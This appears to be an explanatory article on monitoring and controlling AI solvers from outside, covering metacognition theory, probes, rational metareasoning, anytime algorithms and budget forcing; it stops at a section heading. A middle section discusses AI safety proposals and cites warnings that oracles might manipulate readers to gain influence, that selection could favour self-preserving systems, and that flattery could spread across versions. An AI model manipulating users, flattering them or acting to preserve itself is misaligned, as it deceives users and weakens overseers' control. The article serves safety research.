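# Monitoring an AI problem solver from outside: external controllers, verifiers and solvers without a self-model

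## What does it mean to monitor a problem solver from outside?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of a thinking process. A student does this when rechecking a sum or deciding to spend ten more minutes on a question. When a computer program solves problems, someone or something also has to judge how likely an answer is to be right, how long to keep working, and whether the result contains a mistake. An engineer can build those judgements into the problem-solving program (the solver) or put them in separate modules around it. Separate modules might let the solver work without a model of itself, and some AI safety researchers have hoped that such a system would be safer than one that has a self-model.

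A theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof of a mathematical statement. Its user might give it ten minutes. A second program monitors the search and ends it early if the chance of success looks too low, say under 5%. A proof checker, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, checks any resulting proof line by line. The time limit and the stopping rule control how much effort goes into the search, and the checker catches errors. The stopping rule also includes a confidence estimate, which it compares with the 5% threshold. The prover does none of this monitoring and only searches until a signal stops it.

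These jobs require very different amounts of information about the prover. Checking a proof requires none, because its validity doesn't depend on whether it came from a good prover or a random generator of symbols. Estimating the chance of success does require some, because the estimate is about this prover on this kind of problem. It might be based on a record of earlier runs, or on a sign in the current search that usually precedes failure.

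### Two levels

The usual vocabulary for such arrangements comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which supervises it. They took the terms from the mathematician Hilbert's "metamathematics" and the philosopher Carnap's "metalanguage". Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking tells the speaker nothing about the other end, so a system also needs monitoring to regulate its work sensibly.

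The meta level contains a working model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens base the need for this model on a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby, that a controller needs a model of a process in order to steer it towards a goal. They also drew some degenerate cases that have close counterparts in AI. A fixed ten-minute limit is control with no monitoring. A grader that scores every answer but cannot stop or restart anything matches what they call a spylike mechanism. Two solvers that criticise each other's drafts resemble their example of two department chairmen discussing their respective departments, where neither is at the meta level relative to the other.

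Nelson and Narens were describing people, whose two levels are in the same head. But their definitions depend on the direction in which information flows, so they apply just as well when the meta level is a separate program. People are also not very accurate when they monitor themselves. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it with 100% accuracy. They had full control of their study time and whatever access people have to their own memories, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. An internal monitor's judgements therefore have to be compared with results before we trust them, just as an external monitor's do.

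Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, adapt the framework to language models by rewriting it as algorithms. They object that most current reasoning systems generate an answer and then verify or refine it, with no monitoring before generation begins. They link this to a finding by Luo and colleagues that models lose nearly 20% in performance when they commit early to a poor line of reasoning, and seldom recover. The link is a conjecture, since Oh and Gobet ran no experiments, but a checker at the end of the process cannot prevent that early commitment.

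### Self-information and self-models

The claim that a solver "knows nothing about itself" can mean that it treats none of its internal state as being about itself, or that nothing in that state predicts its performance. A chess program could fit the first meaning but not the second. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores each resulting position, for instance +1.5 when White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. The score describes only the position. But suppose an outsider compares the program's moves in thousands of games with those of a much stronger engine, and finds that the chosen move is a mistake more often than usual when the score changes sharply as the search deepens. These changes would then predict the program's errors, although none of its code treats them that way. Anything in a solver's internal state that predicts its own performance is self-information,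 whether or not the solver treats it as being about itself.

A self-model is a representation inside a system that stands for that system and guides what it does. The chess program would have one if it recorded that it misjudges closed positions and used that record to steer its games towards open ones. A language model may complete the words "I am a" with "language model", but its representation of that fact is not a self-model if it has no influence on how the model handles anything else.

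Some cases are borderline. For example, many chess engines search longer when their preferred move keeps changing from one depth to the next. Such an engine uses information about itself to set its own effort, but the counter that tracks these changes describes the current search and hardly represents the engine's habits and weaknesses. It seems reasonable to call this regulation without a self-model, though someone with a looser notion of representation could disagree. Older theories of metacognition include much more than a counter. The psychologist John Flavell's 1979 account, which Oh and Gobet also formalise, includes a store of what a thinker has learned about its own patterns of performance. When an engineer moves supervision into a separate module, a store like that becomes a description of another system.

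### How much an outsider can see

Outside modules differ in how much of the solver they can observe, and it helps to distinguish three degrees of access.

A module with access only to the solver's answers and how long they took can still run a checker, look up the solver's record on similar problems, or pose the same problem several times and compare the answers. Agreement among the answers is an imperfect sign of correctness, because a solver can make the same mistake every time. Human confidence may have a similar flaw. Koriat (2019) takes monitoring to mean tracking the accuracy of object-level performance, and examines the prediction that people's confidence in a choice instead tracks how likely others are to choose the same.

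When the module receives scores as well as answers, it also sees numbers that the solver computes along the way, such as a chess program's evaluations or the probability that a language model assigns to each token (the word or piece of a word that it produces next). The solver computes these numbers for its own task, so somebody has to test them against graded answers to find out whether they also indicate the solver's reliability.

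With internal states, the module reads the solver's working memory directly. In a neural network this consists of long lists of numbers, the hidden states, that each layer passes to the next. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states from problems whose answers they have already graded. In the simplest version the probe takes the list of numbers *h*, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

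P(answer is right) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the output is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The solver's own weights do not change.

A probe is an external module in every engineering sense, since the solver runs exactly the same without it. But the probe reads the solver's hidden states, and it could not predict errors on new problems unless those states already varied with success and failure. A working probe is therefore evidence of self-information in the solver, but not of a self-model, because the solver may not use that information. (The section on whether solvers learn about themselves untrained covers what researchers have found with probes.) If a monitor works well from answers alone, we can't conclude anything from that about the solver's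 internals.

### Why anyone would want a self-ignorant solver

The safety argument grew out of work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Such a system can still affect the world through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned that most oracles would have a motive to word their answers to manipulate readers and gain influence over events, and that a highly intelligent oracle might be very good at it.

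In July 2019 the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes proposed removing an AI's means of manipulation. His post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, describes a system that learns to predict hidden parts of a huge body of data from the rest, and so builds a model of the world in which it has no special status. It might learn from news stories that a certain supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, but it would not identify the project as itself, because its model contains no concept of "me". To find a cure for cancer, a user would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The program would compute the scenario, write it to disk and terminate, and people would then try the therapy.

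To steer the world through its outputs, a system needs to represent both what it is doing ("I wrote 0 into register X") and what follows from it (the programmers read the register and change their behaviour). It can then learn how its decisions affect the world and plan accordingly. Byrnes chose to withhold from the system any knowledge of its own operations, because he thought it would be extremely hard to scrub the data of every trace of its influence. He used a chess program to show how foresight can stay confined. The program plans many moves ahead, but considers only consequences on the board. Physically, a brilliant move is just an arbitrary pattern of switching transistors, and a sequence of operations that happened to send out radio signals would be meaningless as chess. Byrnes recognised that the comparison is limited, because a chess program has no model of the world and the oracle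 would have an excellent one. Keeping the oracle's foresight confined therefore depends on the lack of a link between that model and its own outputs.

In the terms used above, the proposal forbids a self-model but does not restrict self-information. Byrnes suggests that users look at the probabilities the system assigns to its scenarios, to check that they are not absurdly small. This is monitoring from outside with access to scores. He also saw that the oracle could come to model itself in the third person, by reading about the famous oracle in Mexico. As a remedy, he suggested asking for scenarios in which the inventors have no access to any AI oracle.

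Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from 2019, takes a related position from an engineering perspective. Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, resources and time to finish, which people and other services combine into larger systems. The collection as a whole would be general, but no single component would need long-range goals of its own. The theorem prover, with its clock and checker, is a small example of this design. Byrnes is also suspicious of unified agents, but he disagrees with Drexler about where capability will come from. When a reader pointed out the similarity between their proposals, Byrnes replied that he expected self-supervised learning, the training his oracle relies on, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of its data, to far surpass narrow services.

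### The first objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Byrnes's post. Shah granted that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of agency, but denied that anyone knew how to build one. A system often predicts the world better if it represents itself as something that affects the world, so training for accurate prediction may itself produce the self-model that the designer wants to exclude. Byrnes had offered two examples of self-unaware systems, a future descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex. Shah thought both could well turn out self-aware, and remarked that the neocortex example sounded like a description of humans. He also did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether a system would become self-aware.

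Byrnes corrected himself on a different example, an idealised computer that searches all computable hypotheses for the best predictor of its data. He had said that it would contain no "I", but then added that the search selects a predictive program, which is not obviously self-unaware. The correction applies to learned solvers in general, because the designer chooses the training procedure and that procedure determines what the solver represents. Shah's objection is much weaker against a hand-written theorem prover, because an engineer can read its data structures.

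Other commenters attacked the safety claim itself. Byrnes had written that self-preservation seemed out of the question for a system with no knowledge of its own physical existence. One commenter offered evolution as a counterexample, since it represents nothing about itself yet keeps producing things that persist and spread. Byrnes replied by distinguishing between stumbling on a self-preserving action and then repeating it, as a population of bacteria does, and choosing the action from the start through foresight, as a human does. He considered his oracle less self-preserving than either, since it would preserve itself no more often than chance. Another commenter observed that nothing inside the system has to notice the good consequences. If many prediction projects are running and some happen to have a bias that makes their operators less likely to shut them down, then after some years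 the surviving projects will tend to have that bias. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which nobody worries about.

The philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine* separates the two explanations of self-preservation in this exchange. One is that it emerges because staying in existence helps with almost any goal, and the other is that it emerges because selection favours whatever persists. Byrnes's design, if it worked, would block the first route, which needs a planner that can represent its own survival, but not the second. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the conditions for natural selection already hold among AI systems: they vary, later versions descend from earlier ones, and the market weeds out the less successful. The forum essay version of *The Selfish Machine* accepts this but disputes that selection leads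 to selfishness. That seems the right step to argue about, because the outcome depends on which traits selection rewards. If a company keeps whichever version its users rate most highly, flattery can spread from version to version even if none of them has a self-model. The selection objection defeats the claim that a system without a self-model cannot come to act in self-preserving ways, but not the narrower claim that such a system will not plot to do so.

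Byrnes soon dropped the extreme self-unaware design, which his August 2019 follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, called "entirely unnecessary". For safety, the follow-up relied on restrictions in training and use. Engineers fix the training data beforehand, the model stops learning before anyone queries it, and users ask only about hypothetical worlds without advanced AI. Later notes on that post also retract some of its confidence and say he is no longer excited about the direction. His second reason for dropping the self-unaware design was that cutting a system off from information about its own workings might make it worse at modelling the world, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. If the solver keeps no such record, either a module outside it has to keep one or the system goes without one.

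## When is more thinking worth its cost, and what must a controller know to tell?

A controller can stop a solver too early and miss a better answer, or too late and waste time that had other uses. To balance these errors, it needs a way to estimate the value of further computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the usual method to 1968, when James Matheson borrowed it from information value theory. In that theory, which Ronald Howard had published two years earlier, the value of a piece of information is how much it should improve a decision. Matheson valued computations in the same way, and I. J. Good independently proposed doing so for the search in a chess program. On this view, a computation is worth running only if its result might change a decision.

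In the 1980s Eric Horvitz at Stanford, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, turned the idea into a general theory of how to control reasoning, called rational metareasoning. The standard reference is Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Engineers still use the theory in their designs. For example, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, weighs the benefit of model reasoning, tool use and outcome checking against their cost.

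### The value of one more computation

Suppose a solver has an answer worth 0.6, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. One more computation has a 0.3 chance of finding an answer worth 0.9. If it fails, the solver still has the first answer. The expected improvement is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09, and the computation is worth 0.09 minus its cost. The solver should therefore continue if the cost is 0.05 but stop if it is 0.10.

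To put this generally, let *b* stand for the controller's current beliefs about how good the available answers are, and *U*(*b*) for the expected worth of the best one. Running a computation *c* changes the beliefs to *b*′. If the controller stops straight afterwards, the computation is worth

VOC₁(*c*, *b*) = E[*U*(*b*′)] − *U*(*b*) − cost(*c*)

where E is the average over the results that *c* might return. This is the myopic value of computation, since it ignores anything the solver could do later. The full value of computation, in the definition that Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, take from Russell and Wefald, is the expected improvement from running *c* and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. When no computation has a positive value, the controller should stop and use the best answer it has.

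The 0.3 in the example is this solver's chance of finding a better answer with another unit of work on problems like this one. For a weaker solver, whose chance is only 0.1, the expected improvement drops to 0.03. That is less than the cost of 0.05, so the right decision is to stop, even though the problem, the current answer and the cost of time are the same. The controller can tolerate some error in its estimate. The break-even chance is 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17, and any estimate above that gives the right decision for the stronger solver. But the controller does need an estimate, which it can get from a record of past runs without the solver's help.

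Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, measured how quickly a medical program narrowed its estimate of a probability. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and the program must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she isn't, needless ventilation could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The right choice depends on the probability of respiratory failure, which the program computes from a network of 37 linked medical variables. It produces upper and lower bounds on the probability that move closer together as it works. In a typical run, the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds, to about 0.5 after 36 seconds and 0.25 after 72.

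A separate module uses this rate to predict where the bounds might be after more computing, and compares the benefit with the harm of delay. Suppose ventilation is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.3. Once the bounds are 0.4 and 0.65, ventilation is better whatever the exact probability is, so more computing only delays treatment. Horvitz and his coauthors found in sample cases that the program could settle the decision well before it finished the calculation. The 36 seconds are specific to one algorithm, one network and a computer running at 17 MHz. The algorithm itself does not use the figure. Horvitz's team proposed gathering more such figures by running the solver on simulated cases during idle time and storing how it performed.

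### Thinking as a series of decisions

A controller usually has to choose many times, because each result changes what is worth doing next. Hay and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential choice. In every state the decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a certain probability. In the metalevel version:

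- A state is a set of beliefs about the options, given the results of all computations so far.
- The actions are the computations the solver could run next, together with one special action, stopping.
- Each computation has a reward of −*c*, its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected worth of the best option, and it ends the process.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that a computation will return each possible result.

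Suppose a solver compares two plans by simulating them, with each simulation ending in success or failure. If the controller starts with no information about a plan's success rate, its estimate after *s* successes in *n* simulations is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A plan with three successes in four simulations has an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67. One more success would raise this to 0.71, and one more failure would lower it to 0.57. If the other plan has a known success rate of 0.6, a success would leave the choice unchanged, while a failure would make the controller switch plans and gain 0.03. Failure has a probability of one third, so another simulation would raise the expected success rate by about 0.01, before accounting for the computation it uses.

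Here the transition probabilities come from the statistics of sampling. There is no such formula for a program that searches for proofs, so somebody has to measure how often its searches succeed. The mathematics allows the beliefs to be kept outside the solver. A controller can hold the beliefs, probabilities and costs, while the solver only runs the computation it receives and returns the result. This is the one-way arrangement that Nelson and Narens described. Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 model of human memory search in the same form, in which the feeling of knowing something signals that further searching is likely to be worthwhile.

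### A ceiling on useful thinking

Hay and his coauthors proved that an optimal controller cannot, on average, run more computations than a certain limit:

E[*N*] ≤ (E[max *Uᵢ*] − max *μᵢ*) / *c*

*N* is the number of computations, *Uᵢ* is the true worth of option *i*, and *μᵢ* is its expected worth on present beliefs. The difference in the brackets is the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the true worth of every option before choosing. An optimal controller could always stop at once, so its expected computation cost can't be more than the improvement it expects. That improvement can't be more than the value of perfect information, and dividing this value by the cost per computation gives the limit. In the first example no answer can be worth more than 1, so perfect information would add at most 0.4. Each computation costs 0.05, so an optimal controller runs at most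 eight on average.

A controller can calculate this ceiling without knowing how the solver works, because it depends only on the possible values of the options and the resources each step uses, but how far below the ceiling the controller should stop depends on the solver.

The limit applies to the average, not to every run. Suppose one plan succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. If each simulation uses few enough resources, the best policy keeps simulating the second plan while its simulated successes and failures differ by no more than one. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough, though very long runs are extremely unlikely. Contrary to intuition, the best policy can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, because the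 resources already used can't be recovered and the next simulation may still be worth running.

In some problems, there is a fixed upper limit on how many simulations are worth running. When one plan has a known success rate and the other is equally likely to have any rate, the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each simulation. At a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22.

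### Looking one step ahead

The simplest controller uses the myopic value, which is the value of a computation assuming that no others follow it. It runs the computation that looks best by this measure and stops when none is worth its cost. Hay and his coauthors proved that whenever this myopic policy computes, the optimal policy does too, because the optimal policy could also run one computation and then stop. If doing so is better than stopping now, then stopping now can't be the best choice. A myopic controller with correct probabilities therefore never continues when it should have stopped, although it may choose the wrong computation. This guarantee doesn't hold if the probabilities are wrong. For example, a controller that assumes a 0.3 chance of success when the real chance is 0.1 may run a computation that costs 0.05 for an expected improvement of only 0.03.

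It can also stop too early. Suppose the solver again has an answer worth 0.6, and each computation subtracts 0.05 from the net value. The first computation has a 0.5 chance of finding a lemma, an intermediate result. The lemma alone doesn't improve the answer, but with it, a second computation has a 0.8 chance of producing an answer worth 0.9.

The myopic controller evaluates only the first step, which costs 0.05 and improves nothing by itself, so it stops with 0.6. A controller that plans two steps ahead evaluates the second step first. Once the solver has the lemma, that step is worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.19. The solver has a 0.5 chance of finding the lemma, so the first step is worth 0.5 × 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.045. The solver should therefore search for the lemma, which raises the expected result after costs from 0.6 to 0.645.

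A companion theorem gives a partial test for this kind of mistake. Stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computation could lead to. The example fails the test because the myopic policy would continue once it had the lemma. Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. In their example of where this condition fails, an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more could be. In mathematics, too, many steps may bring no visible progress before the one that completes a proof.

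Even so, a one-step rule can work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the rule's assumption that each computation is the last does not hold in general. Yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. A controller can also repeat the calculation after every step, so the assumption does not prevent further computation.

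### Why the exact value is out of reach

A controller could avoid stopping too early by computing the full value of computation, but doing so usually takes too much computation itself. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, illustrate the difficulty with a newspaper company that has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it will save in each city for each hour of computing. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the best schedule is completely different, because the company can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city.

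They proved that this kind of allocation is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known exact method grows explosively in the worst cases. The problem is this hard even though the company can predict its solver's performance perfectly. The difficulty goes away if returns diminish throughout in every city, but many algorithms begin with a set-up phase that improves nothing. Choosing which of several options to evaluate is also NP-hard, even when evaluating each one takes a single step. They did not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern the hardest cases, and approximate methods may do well on ordinary ones.

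*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) models a controller that decides at each moment whether to let the solver run or to act on the solver's current plan. The controller's state includes the solver's entire internal configuration, and the proof assumes that the controller knows in advance how the solver will move from one configuration to the next. Solving this metareasoning problem exactly is at most polynomially harder than running the solver to the end. However, the proof constructs the controller's decision problem by running the solver until it finishes, and by then the original problem is solved. Without further assumptions about how the solver behaves, there may be no way to avoid this full run.

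A controller also uses time, and deciding how much it may use is another metareasoning problem. Solving that problem takes time too, and so on without end. A chess player's clock runs while she considers a move, while she considers whether to keep considering it, and while she wonders whether that is a good use of her time. Sezener's *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that with a good solver, perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same answer after more computation, though a modest amount of metareasoning can do better than either. Horvitz's *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, an older Stanford paper that appeared online in 2021, studies how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning a solution and carrying it out.

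The same regress arises in philosophical theories of rational choice. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses two established responses. One weakens the demands of rationality, and the other judges behaviour by the deliberation behind it, not just the act itself.

### Ways around the regress

The response that takes the least computation is to accept a rough estimate and do almost no work to improve it. Hay and his coauthors did this for Go. Most Go programs of the time chose which moves to simulate with UCT, a method from the mathematics of slot machines. UCT tends to avoid options that look poor, because a gambler loses money on a bad machine. But simulating a bad move uses only computing time, and that move may be the most informative one. Hay and his coauthors replaced UCT at the first move of each simulated game with a simple bound on the value of information,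 and stopped simulating when that bound became too small. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the original. They found the stopping threshold by playing trial games, so this controller also relied on measurements of its solver.

Another response is to do the heavy computation beforehand. A computation's value, before subtracting its cost, usually lies between the gain from a single step and the gain from perfect information, which are both much easier to calculate. Callaway and his coauthors therefore built a controller that takes a weighted mixture of such quantities, subtracts a weighted cost, and learns the weights from simulated problems. In one test, it had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the learned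 controller came within about 5% of the optimum at every cost level. It beat the myopic policy by 20% on average in the cases where more than one observation was worthwhile.

The search for the weights tried 500 settings and ran 2,500 simulated problems for each. That is a lot of computing for one decision, but very little when spread over the millions a controller will make. However, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, report that the method's running time grows exponentially with the size of the planning problem. They reduced the computation by having one controller choose a goal and another plan the route to it. For the board game Hex, Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve on UCT when the program was limited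 to a small number of computations. Researchers have since adapted stopping rules to language models, and De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made the value of computation part of the training reward.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, changed the question itself. They objected that the theory asks for the best possible deliberation on each decision but does not charge for the work of finding it. They asked instead which program, out of all those that a given machine can run, does best on average in a given range of environments:

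*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that run on machine *M*

Here *V* is the average value of the program's results in the environments **E**. A program that reaches this standard is bounded-optimal. Metareasoning delays the program like any other computation, so it does only as much as is worth the delay. This ends the regress for the running program, but someone still has to find that program. For tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one best program must exist, but Russell and Subramanian had not found it.

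In simpler cases they could prove what the best program is, and it may contain no controller. Suppose three procedures give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a known deadline of six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by 0.05, it runs the seven-second one. Neither program estimates anything about itself while it runs, because the designer has already used the procedures' speed and quality to make the choice. If someone then replaces a procedure with a slower one, the program will keep running it until the designer measures again.

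## Can an outside controller set how long a solver thinks?

When procedures have fixed running times, a designer can choose between them in advance from a short list of how fast each one is and how good its results are. Many solvers have no fixed running time. A route planner, for example, may start with a rough route and keep shortening it for as long as it runs, so its controller needs to estimate roughly how good the route will be at every possible stopping point.

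*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gave the name anytime algorithms to programs that can be interrupted at any point and still return an answer, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. Its example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot must classify each object after it emerges from behind a partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer image analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the available time varies. An anytime algorithm suits this job because the robot can use whatever time it has. The robot can also pause work on one object and return to it later with almost no overhead.

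### Dividing a budget with performance profiles

A performance profile is a table or curve that gives a solver's expected answer quality for each amount of computation. Suppose a language model has 10,000 tokens to divide between two problems, and earlier runs on similar problems give these chances of success:

| | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Problem B | 0.1 | 0.7 |

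If A gets 2,000 tokens and B gets 8,000, the expected number of solutions is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The reverse split gives only 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A controller with access to the first column alone would probably favour A and choose the worse split. With the whole table it can choose correctly without observing the model at work. (Whether a model could ration a shared budget equally well by itself is a separate question.)

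Dean and Boddy's own method divides the time into small slices and gives each slice to the problem whose profile is then rising most steeply. They showed that if returns diminish, making the slices small enough brings the schedule as close as desired to the best one. Suppose the chances above rise evenly between the measured points, and each slice is 2,000 tokens. The first slice goes to A and raises its chance by 0.5. The next slice would add only about 0.03 to A's chance but 0.1 to B's, so B gets that slice and the three after it, and the total is again 1.2. However, B's returns increase, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. If B's chance at 2,000 tokens were zero, A would get the first four slices and B would never get enough to succeed.

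Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, distinguish two ways to use a profile. With a fixed allocation, the controller sets the running time before the solver starts:

*t*\* = argmax Σ Pr(*q* | *t*) · *U*(*q*, *t*), over all running times *t*

Pr(*q* | *t*) is the probability that the solver reaches quality *q* in time *t*, *U*(*q*, *t*) is the worth of such an answer at that time, and the sum runs over all quality levels. This works well if the solver improves at much the same rate on every problem. If the rate varies, the controller does better to check the current answer at intervals and decide each time whether to go on. It then needs a more detailed profile, Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*), which gives the chance of moving from quality *q* to quality *q*′ in a further time Δ*t*. The value of having an answer of quality *q* at time *t* is the larger of two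 numbers:

*V*(*q*, *t*) = max { *U*(*q*, *t*), Σ Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) · *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) }

The controller compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and deciding well later. A program can calculate both values for every quality level and time step before the solver runs, working backwards from the last time step. With ten quality levels and a hundred time steps, this takes roughly 10,000 small calculations. During the run, the controller only looks up whether to stop. Because the values take every later decision into account, this policy avoids the one-step rule's mistake of stopping just before a late improvement. If checking the answer also takes time, the same method can choose how long to wait before the next check.

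All this assumes that the controller can measure how good the current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein illustrate the difficulty with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The shortest tour might have length 100 in one case and 250 in another. A tour of length 260 would be poor in the first case and nearly perfect in the second, but the controller has only the 260 to go on. Sometimes it can instead use a bound on how far the tour is from the shortest. The difficulty is greater with a language model, because its answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and the controller usually can't determine which.

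Larson and Sandholm, in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, found that richer profiles, which record how quality developed over the course of earlier runs, led to significantly better stopping decisions in two real-world domains. But profiles also take work to build. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that a profile often requires solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take days or weeks, and that engineers must repeat the work whenever they change the algorithm. Their controller instead fits a curve to the quality of the answers so far in the current run and extends it to predict later quality. On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, it lost 1.1 to 1.6% of the best achievable utility, against 1.8 to 3.7% for a controller with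 a precomputed profile. The only assumption built into it is that improvement tends to slow down. It gets everything else about the solver from the current run, so it must be able to measure quality at each step.

### Halting units

A different approach is to train a neural network and its stopping rule together. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit to networks that repeat a processing step. After each step, the unit computes a score between 0 and 1 from the network's hidden state, and the network stops when the total score reaches a threshold just below 1. The final output is an average of the outputs from each step, weighted by their scores. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after the third step, and the last weight is reduced to 0.5 so that the weights add up to 1.

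Training also penalises slowness. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applied the method to image recognition, defines the "ponder cost" as the number of steps plus the last weight, or 3.5 in this example. Training adds this cost, multiplied by a constant, to the penalty for errors, so the network learns to stop earlier unless further steps improve its output enough. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) notes that the ponder cost can jump. Suppose the second, third and fourth scores are all one third. As the first score rises past about one third, the network drops from four steps to three, and the cost falls from about 4 to 3.3. Training works by small adjustments, so it handles such jumps badly. PonderNet, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, avoids the jump. Its halting unit outputs a probability of stopping at each step, and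 training uses the average error over the possible stopping points.

A halting unit does the controller's job, but it is hardly an outside module, because it is trained together with the solver. That training can make the solver's hidden states carry the information the unit needs. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), for example, trains a vision network and its halting mechanism jointly. Trained length control in language models has a similar effect, whereas an outside controller can use only the signals that the solver already produces.

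### Cutting thinking short or prolonging it

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, produces a marker that ends the thinking, and then gives its answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, control the length from outside with a method they call budget forcing, which edits this text as the model produces it:

1. The controller counts the tokens the model has spent on thinking.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, the controller inserts the end marker itself, and the model goes straight to its best current answer.
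3. If the model produces the end marker too early, the controller suppresses it and adds the word "Wait". The model then carries on from there, and often rechecks its work.
4. The controller can repeat the third step. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation by one of the *s1* researchers, describes doing so two, four or six times.

The second step lets the controller interrupt a reasoning model at any point and get an answer, which is one property of an anytime algorithm. Just stating a limit in the prompt does not achieve this. Muennighoff and colleagues tried five limits on the 30 problems of AIME24, the 2024 round of an American high-school competition. At the smallest limit, the model scored 26.7% when it could exceed the limit, but only 3.3%, or one problem, when the controller enforced it. Enforcement did not change accuracy at the four larger limits.

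Prolonging the thinking raised accuracy on AIME24 from 50 to 57%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to two more correct answers. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cite the result as evidence that a model may offer an answer before its reasoning has finished. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the same method on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Adding "Wait" once moved its AIME24 score from 44.9 to 45.6%, which is within the margin of error, and did not improve its score on the 2025 problems. The researchers also trained a special token to replace "Wait" while keeping the model's weights fixed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy was 88.6% with no intervention, 89.7% with "Wait" and 94.6% with the trained token. The trained token helped very little on the two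 AIME sets.

Budget forcing uses only a token count and the end marker. It needs no profile of the solver, but an engineer still has to find by trial how many times adding "Wait" helps. It cannot distinguish a problem the model has already solved from one it is still making progress on, so it applies the same limits to both.

### Stopping on confidence

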